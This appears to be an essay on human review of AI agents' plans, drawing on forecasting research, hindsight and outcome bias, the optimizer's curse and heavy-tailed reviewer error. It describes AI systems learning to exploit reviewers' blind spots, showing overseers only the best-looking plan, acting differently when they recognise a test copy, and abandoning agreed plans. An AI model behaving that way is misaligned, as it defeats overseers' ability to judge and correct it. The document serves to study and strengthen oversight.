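| Life support | Intensive care doctors | Whether the patient would have recovered | Hospitals that continued treatment | Probably too pessimistic when the evidence is weak | Good when two or more signs agree | Deaths that seem to confirm the forecast |
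| Randomized trials | Oncologists, investigators, behavioural scientists | Effects of treatments nobody tries | The trials themselves | Often too optimistic | None to fair | Complete but slow |
| Simulated worlds | Superforecasters, the public, AI models | The same world after a different choice | Rerunning the simulation | Unclear | Superforecasters better than a control group | Complete if someone reruns it |
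| AI plans | Experts and users | Results of rejected plans | Carrying out plans whatever reviewers thought | Usually too optimistic | Weak, except in very simple worlds | Often fast, but only on approved plans |

### Fair averages and poor rankings

People were often better at predicting how common an outcome would be than at predicting which cases it would occur in. One group of oncologists was nearly right about the share of cancer trials that would succeed but could hardly tell which ones would. Si and colleagues' reviewers showed a similar pattern when they judged the experts' research ideas.

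There were exceptions. The trial investigators surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues had the opposite fault. They were far too optimistic but ranked their trials fairly well. The oncologists in Doussau and colleagues' study did reasonably well at both.

Many of the ranking errors came from giving too much weight to whatever stood out. Judges reacted to the seriousness of the current charge, emergency doctors to chest pain, psychiatrists to delusions and research experts to complicated mathematics. People reviewing an AI's plan would probably give too much weight to its clear, confident presentation, which a language model can produce very easily.

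The direction of error differed much more between cases. It seems to depend partly on which mistake is more unpleasant for the person deciding. A psychiatrist who releases a violent patient may be criticized in the newspapers, whereas an investigator has good reason to hope that a trial will work. A correction learned in one setting could therefore make judgments worse in another. A user who wants a task finished will probably approve too much, while a safety officer who expects blame for any accident may refuse too much.

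Because skill varied so widely among the bail judges, Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight is necessarily correct.

### When a weak reviewer is still worth having

Despite this record, the main argument for reviewing an AI's plans in advance is that some harms cannot be undone. A reviewer with modest skill may be worth having for plans that risk such harms. For other plans, the review may be a nuisance, and it may be better to let the AI act and then judge the results.

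Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 plans. Of these, 990 are good and gain 1 point each, while 10 are harmful and lose 50 points each. A reviewer refuses half of the harmful plans and a tenth of the good ones. An overseer who judges results afterwards notices every harmful outcome and repairs as much of the harm as possible. The table shows the total points.

| Oversight | No harm can be undone | 80% of each harm can be undone |
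|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 490 |
| Approval in advance | 641 | 641 |
| Judging results afterwards | 490 | 890 |
| Both | 641 | 841 |

If none of the harm can be undone, refusing 5 harmful plans saves 250 points and refusing 99 good ones loses 99, so the reviewer is useful even though 95% of the refusals are wrong. In this example, requiring approval in advance is worthwhile only if less than about 60% of the harm can be undone.

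The example makes judging afterwards look better than it is, because it assumes that the overseer notices every harmful result. People who worked with coding agents often missed faults that the automatic checks did not catch. Approval in advance is also used in training, where methods such as MONA rely on it to remove the incentive to cheat over several steps.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

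Knowing the result can also distort an overseer's view of the decision. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students short accounts of obscure events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some did not learn how the event ended. Others read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

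In one group, students who had not learned the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Learning the outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons in the experiment, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats.

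Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In another study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to remember their predictions. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

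An overseer with hindsight bias would think a failed plan's warning signs had been obvious. That is unfair to whoever approved the plan, but Fischhoff was more concerned about the bias's effect on learning, because people who do not notice that an event surprised them have no reason to change how they make predictions.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

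Reviews of the wider research find a modest hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant et al., 2004) found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. Most of those 95 studies were published, and journals tend to favour positive results, so the true average may be lower. Hindsight bias is probably real, but too small in most settings to be a strong reason for ignoring results.

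Outcome bias is a different error, in which people who know exactly what the risks were still rate a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, students gave his doctor's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

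Only 20 students took part in that experiment, and each rated both versions, so some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. They rated the two versions equally in 46% of the matched pairs, the successful version higher in 44% and the failed version higher in 9%. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count. Outcome bias therefore has firmer support than Fischhoff's original result.

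However, considering the outcome is not always a mistake. It was a mistake in Baron and Hershey's study because they told the students everything the doctor knew. When an evaluator knows less than the person who made the decision, a bad result is evidence that the decision was careless, particularly if that person has a motive to mislead. An overseer often knows less than an AI agent about what the agent has read or tried, and in those cases can reasonably use the result to judge how well the agent acted.

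Luck also matters less when an overseer rates many similar actions. If an operation kills 8% of patients, an evaluator who looks only at results will condemn it about 8% of the time, so the average rating will still reflect its risk. Outcome bias is therefore a bigger problem for an inquiry into one accident than for a training process that covers thousands of attempts.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

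Approval in advance often involves comparing several plans. Even a reviewer whose errors average zero will overrate the plan that comes out on top, because a plan can look best either by being good or by receiving a generous error. Suppose that a plan's true value V and the reviewer's error e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reviewer sees only

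S = V + e,

which has a variance of 2. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in S, so on average only half of a high score is value. The plan is really worth 1.09. The best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth 3.55 and is worth 1.77.

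Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The error lies in the estimate and not in choosing the best-looking option, as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, though the name suggests otherwise. The average plan here is worth 0, so the reviewer gains 1.09 by choosing from 10 plans, while a perfect reviewer would gain 1.54.

Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper shows how the disappointment depends on the gaps between the options' true values. With three options of equal value, the chosen one is worth 0.85 less than it seemed, on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time. The disappointment is therefore largest when the options are nearly equal,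 which is also when the choice matters least.

Overestimating the best plan does more damage when the overseer must also decide whether to go ahead at all. Suppose leaving things as they are is worth 1.5. The best of the 10 plans appears to be worth 2.18, so an overseer who takes that figure literally will approve it, although it is worth only 1.09 on average. The plan was a sensible pick among the 10, but carrying it out is worse on average than leaving things as they are.

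The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar plans. With a mean of 0, the expected value of a plan with score S is

E[V | S] = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

In the example, this halves every score and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change if the reviewer understands some plans better than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the reviewer's errors, and an unfamiliar plan scores 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2. The adjusted values are 1.2 and 0.5, so the familiar plan is the better choice. Without the adjustment, an overseer would tend to pick whichever plan was hardest to judge.

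The effect is much larger when reviewers are poor at telling good plans from bad ones. If a reviewer's scores correlate at only 0.2 with the plans' true values, the best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth 7.7 but is worth 0.31.

### Rare large errors

If the reviewer's errors are normally distributed, comparing more plans always helps a little. This stops being true if the reviewer occasionally makes an enormous mistake. Suppose the reviewer overrates 1% of plans by random amounts so large that one of them gets the highest rating whenever any are present. The table shows the average true value of the chosen plan.

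| Plans compared | Ordinary errors only | Chance that a badly overrated plan is present | Value if the overrated plans are average | Value if each overrated plan is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 | −1.25 |
| 500 | 2.15 | 99% | 0.01 | −2.97 |

If the overrated plans are average, the benefit of choice peaks at around 20 plans and then disappears. If they are harmful, choosing from 100 plans is much worse than picking one at random.

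Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. An error is "heavy-tailed" if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If such an error is independent of the true value, and the true value has much lighter tails, very high scores eventually carry no information about value. An extreme score is then more likely to come from a single huge error than from an excellent plan. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, for one kind of heavy-tailed error, using a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal can be counterproductive for selecting anything narrower than about the top half.

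These are mathematical possibilities, and the evidence from AI systems is more reassuring. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, AI systems that score other models' answers. They compared picking the highest-scoring answer from a small set with picking it from a large one. Across several subjects, larger sets rarely gave worse answers, and every case in which they did involved writing code.

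Gui and colleagues found that hiding information from a reward model can make it choose less accurately when it has more answers to choose from. When one model saw the answers to mathematics problems but not the questions, it chose most accurately from sets of 4 answers and was about 6 percentage points less accurate with sets of 256. When the model also saw the questions, they found no statistically reliable decline. An overseer who approves a plan without seeing the system it will change may be in a similar position.

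They also show that a fault confined to the top 1% of scores is almost invisible until the reviewer compares around 100 options. Good results from comparing 10 plans therefore do not show that the same reviewer can safely compare 1,000.

### Proposers that learn what looks good

So far, the reviewer's errors have been accidental, but an AI trained to win approval can learn which features of a plan cause them. It may then produce plans unlike any the reviewer has seen, and the earlier relationship between the reviewer's scores and the plans' value may no longer hold, as happened on a small scale with the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

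An overseer might not notice how much selection has taken place. If an agent drafts 500 plans, scores them with a model of its user and presents only the one with the highest score, the user sees a single plan and has no reason to suspect that the agent chose it for looking good.

Developers often try to limit this problem by penalising a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an extremely high average score by producing a wildly overrated answer on rare occasions, which barely changes its overall behaviour. They found no sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, but warn that future ones may differ.

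Choosing from a limited set of plans seems safer than training against the reviewer's scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of n answers avoids the severe failure that training can cause. This is a reason to keep some reviewers out of training, so the AI never learns what they overlook.

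### What should carry over to AI plans

As in courts and hospitals, people who reject an AI's plan won't see what it would have done, so they won't learn whether they were wrong to reject it. They will probably also overrate plausible plans, as people have in experiments with AI plans. An AI's forecasts of its own success deserve as much suspicion as the trial investigators' forecasts did, at least until someone has checked a series of them.

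Other findings may make AI oversight look harder than it is. A bail judge may wait months to learn whether a defendant returned to court, but a coding agent can finish its work in minutes. An overseer could collect hundreds of results in the time it takes to complete one cancer trial. That should make learning easier, although overseers can't learn from faults that nobody notices.

Software engineers also have options that judges and doctors lack. They can save a copy of a database before an agent changes it, restore the copy if something goes wrong, or run the whole plan on the copy first. Many false approvals then do very little harm. Copies do not help with plans that send money, publish private information or persuade people, because the most important effects of those plans happen outside the computer.

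Unfamiliar strategies are a reason to expect less accurate judgments than in the earlier cases. Psychiatrists and judges see the same kinds of people year after year, but a capable AI may propose something no reviewer has seen attempted, leaving no similar cases for comparison. AI models also change, so a reviewer's record with last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's, much as predictions about the Baxstrom patients may have gone out of date.

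Another difference is that an agent can depart from the plan a person approved. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 11.5% of about 6,600 user reports described an agent leaving the expected course, for example by abandoning a plan it had agreed with the user. Only 1.8% complained about an unexpected plan. These reports come from people who had a problem, so they do not show how often agents depart from their plans. They do suggest that a person who reads the plan carefully will still miss many failures.

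### Recorded probabilities and base rates

The easiest remedy is for reviewers to write down a probability before they see the result. Fischhoff's Nixon study shows why they shouldn't rely on memory. According to his later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they used to think might reduce it. A written forecast makes most of that reconstruction unnecessary.

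Stating a probability may also reduce bias. The cancer doctors' survival forecasts were less biased when they gave probabilities than when they had to choose a category. But writing forecasts down will not improve them by itself, and a refused plan still has no result to compare with its forecast.

The evidence for using base rates is stronger. An algorithm that used them predicted the outcomes of cancer trials much better than the oncologists did. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that training made forecasters more accurate. The training encouraged them to think about classes of similar events.

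An overseer could start from the base rate, meaning the share of similar plans that went badly, and adjust it for what is unusual about the new plan. The base rate is also needed to correct for the optimizer's curse. But a base rate calculated only from approved plans will usually make the kinds of plan that reviewers tend to refuse look safer than they are, and a plan unlike any earlier one has no base rate.

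### More reviewers or better ones

Asking several people helps if they make different mistakes. In the example with 10 plans, averaging the scores of five reviewers with independent errors raises the value of the chosen plan from 1.09 to 1.40. If half the variance of each reviewer's error is common to all five, the value rises only to 1.22, and even an unlimited number of such reviewers would raise it only to 1.26.

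Averaging would have helped much more with the flu vaccination forecasts than with the gym forecasts, which fits this pattern. Groups of five experts did no better than chance at choosing between the research ideas in Wen and colleagues' study. Several AI reviewers built on the same model will probably overlook many of the same problems, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among people with different training.

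Selecting skilled reviewers looks more promising, because skill lasted among both bail judges and superforecasters. Experience was a much weaker guide to skill, so reviewers have to be selected on measured results. Satopää and others, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that methods for improving forecasts in the tournament worked mainly by reducing noise and less by adding information, so a good reviewer may be someone who ignores irrelevant details.

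An organisation would need about 200 plans with known results to be reasonably sure of telling a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. With fewer plans, the optimizer's curse applies again. If 25 reviewers with no skill each judged 20 plans, the best of them would get about 14 right and look like an expert. Anyone who selects reviewers should therefore test them again on new plans before relying on them.

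More freedom to override a rule suits only people who have shown they use it well. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode guidance hired worse employees.

### Carrying out a plan in stages

An overseer who approves only the next part of a plan has to predict less at a time. The evidence from life support favours this approach, because tests repeated in the second week wrongly predicted a poor outcome for fewer patients than tests in the first. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people who could check an agent's actions were better at catching a bad travel itinerary than people who could edit only the plan. The results of early steps can also show that an agent has departed from the plan.

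*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow of this kind. Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks for unresolved choices that could affect the outcome and asks the user about them before starting any work that depends on the answer. It also reviews its results before reporting to the user, for example after 10 tool uses or five minutes of work. The agent does this checking itself, which saves the user effort but makes the workflow only as reliable as the agent.

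Approving a plan in stages takes more of the overseer's attention. Anthropic's testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after dozens of routine requests, and He and colleagues note that people will not use an assistant that takes more effort to control than the task itself. It would make sense to ask for approval only before steps that cannot be undone. Placing those steps as late as possible would give the overseer the most evidence to decide on. This approach helps little when the irreversible step comes first.

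### Testing a random sample of refused plans

All of these remedies work better if someone knows what the refused plans would have done. The most direct way to find out is to run a random sample of them where they can do no harm, such as on a copy of the system. If reviewers instead pick the refusals they feel least sure about, the results will not represent the rest.

The reviewer in the earlier example approved 60 plans and refused 40. If someone tests 10 of the refused plans at random and 3 go badly, the best estimate is that 12 of the 40 were bad, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 24. The share of correct decisions was therefore probably between 58% and 78%, whereas the records alone were consistent with anything from 54% to 94%. By this estimate, the reviewer did worse than if they had approved every plan, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad, but the interval is too wide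 to be sure.

A larger programme would soon give a clearer answer. If an organisation refused 400 plans and tested 100 of them, and 30 went badly, it could estimate that 30% of the refused plans were bad, give or take about 8 percentage points. It could then check whether its reviewers' most pessimistic forecasts were right, which ordinary records never allow. Whoever grades the reviewers should look at these rates rather than single tests, because one bad test result could make a careless reviewer seem wise. In experiments with gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people thought better of a decision when the rejected option happened to turn out badly.

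The argument for random tests relies more on earlier cases, such as the Baxstrom transfers, than on trials of the method itself. A court could not ethically release dangerous defendants at random to measure its judges' skill, but running a rejected software plan on a copy raises no such objection and may take only some computing time.

The method is weakest for the plans that matter most. If one refused plan in 1,000 would be catastrophic, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. A copy of a database will show whether a plan loses orders, but not how customers would respond to an email, and an agent that recognises the copy may behave differently there. An overseer still has to rely on untested forecasts to judge the most consequential plans.
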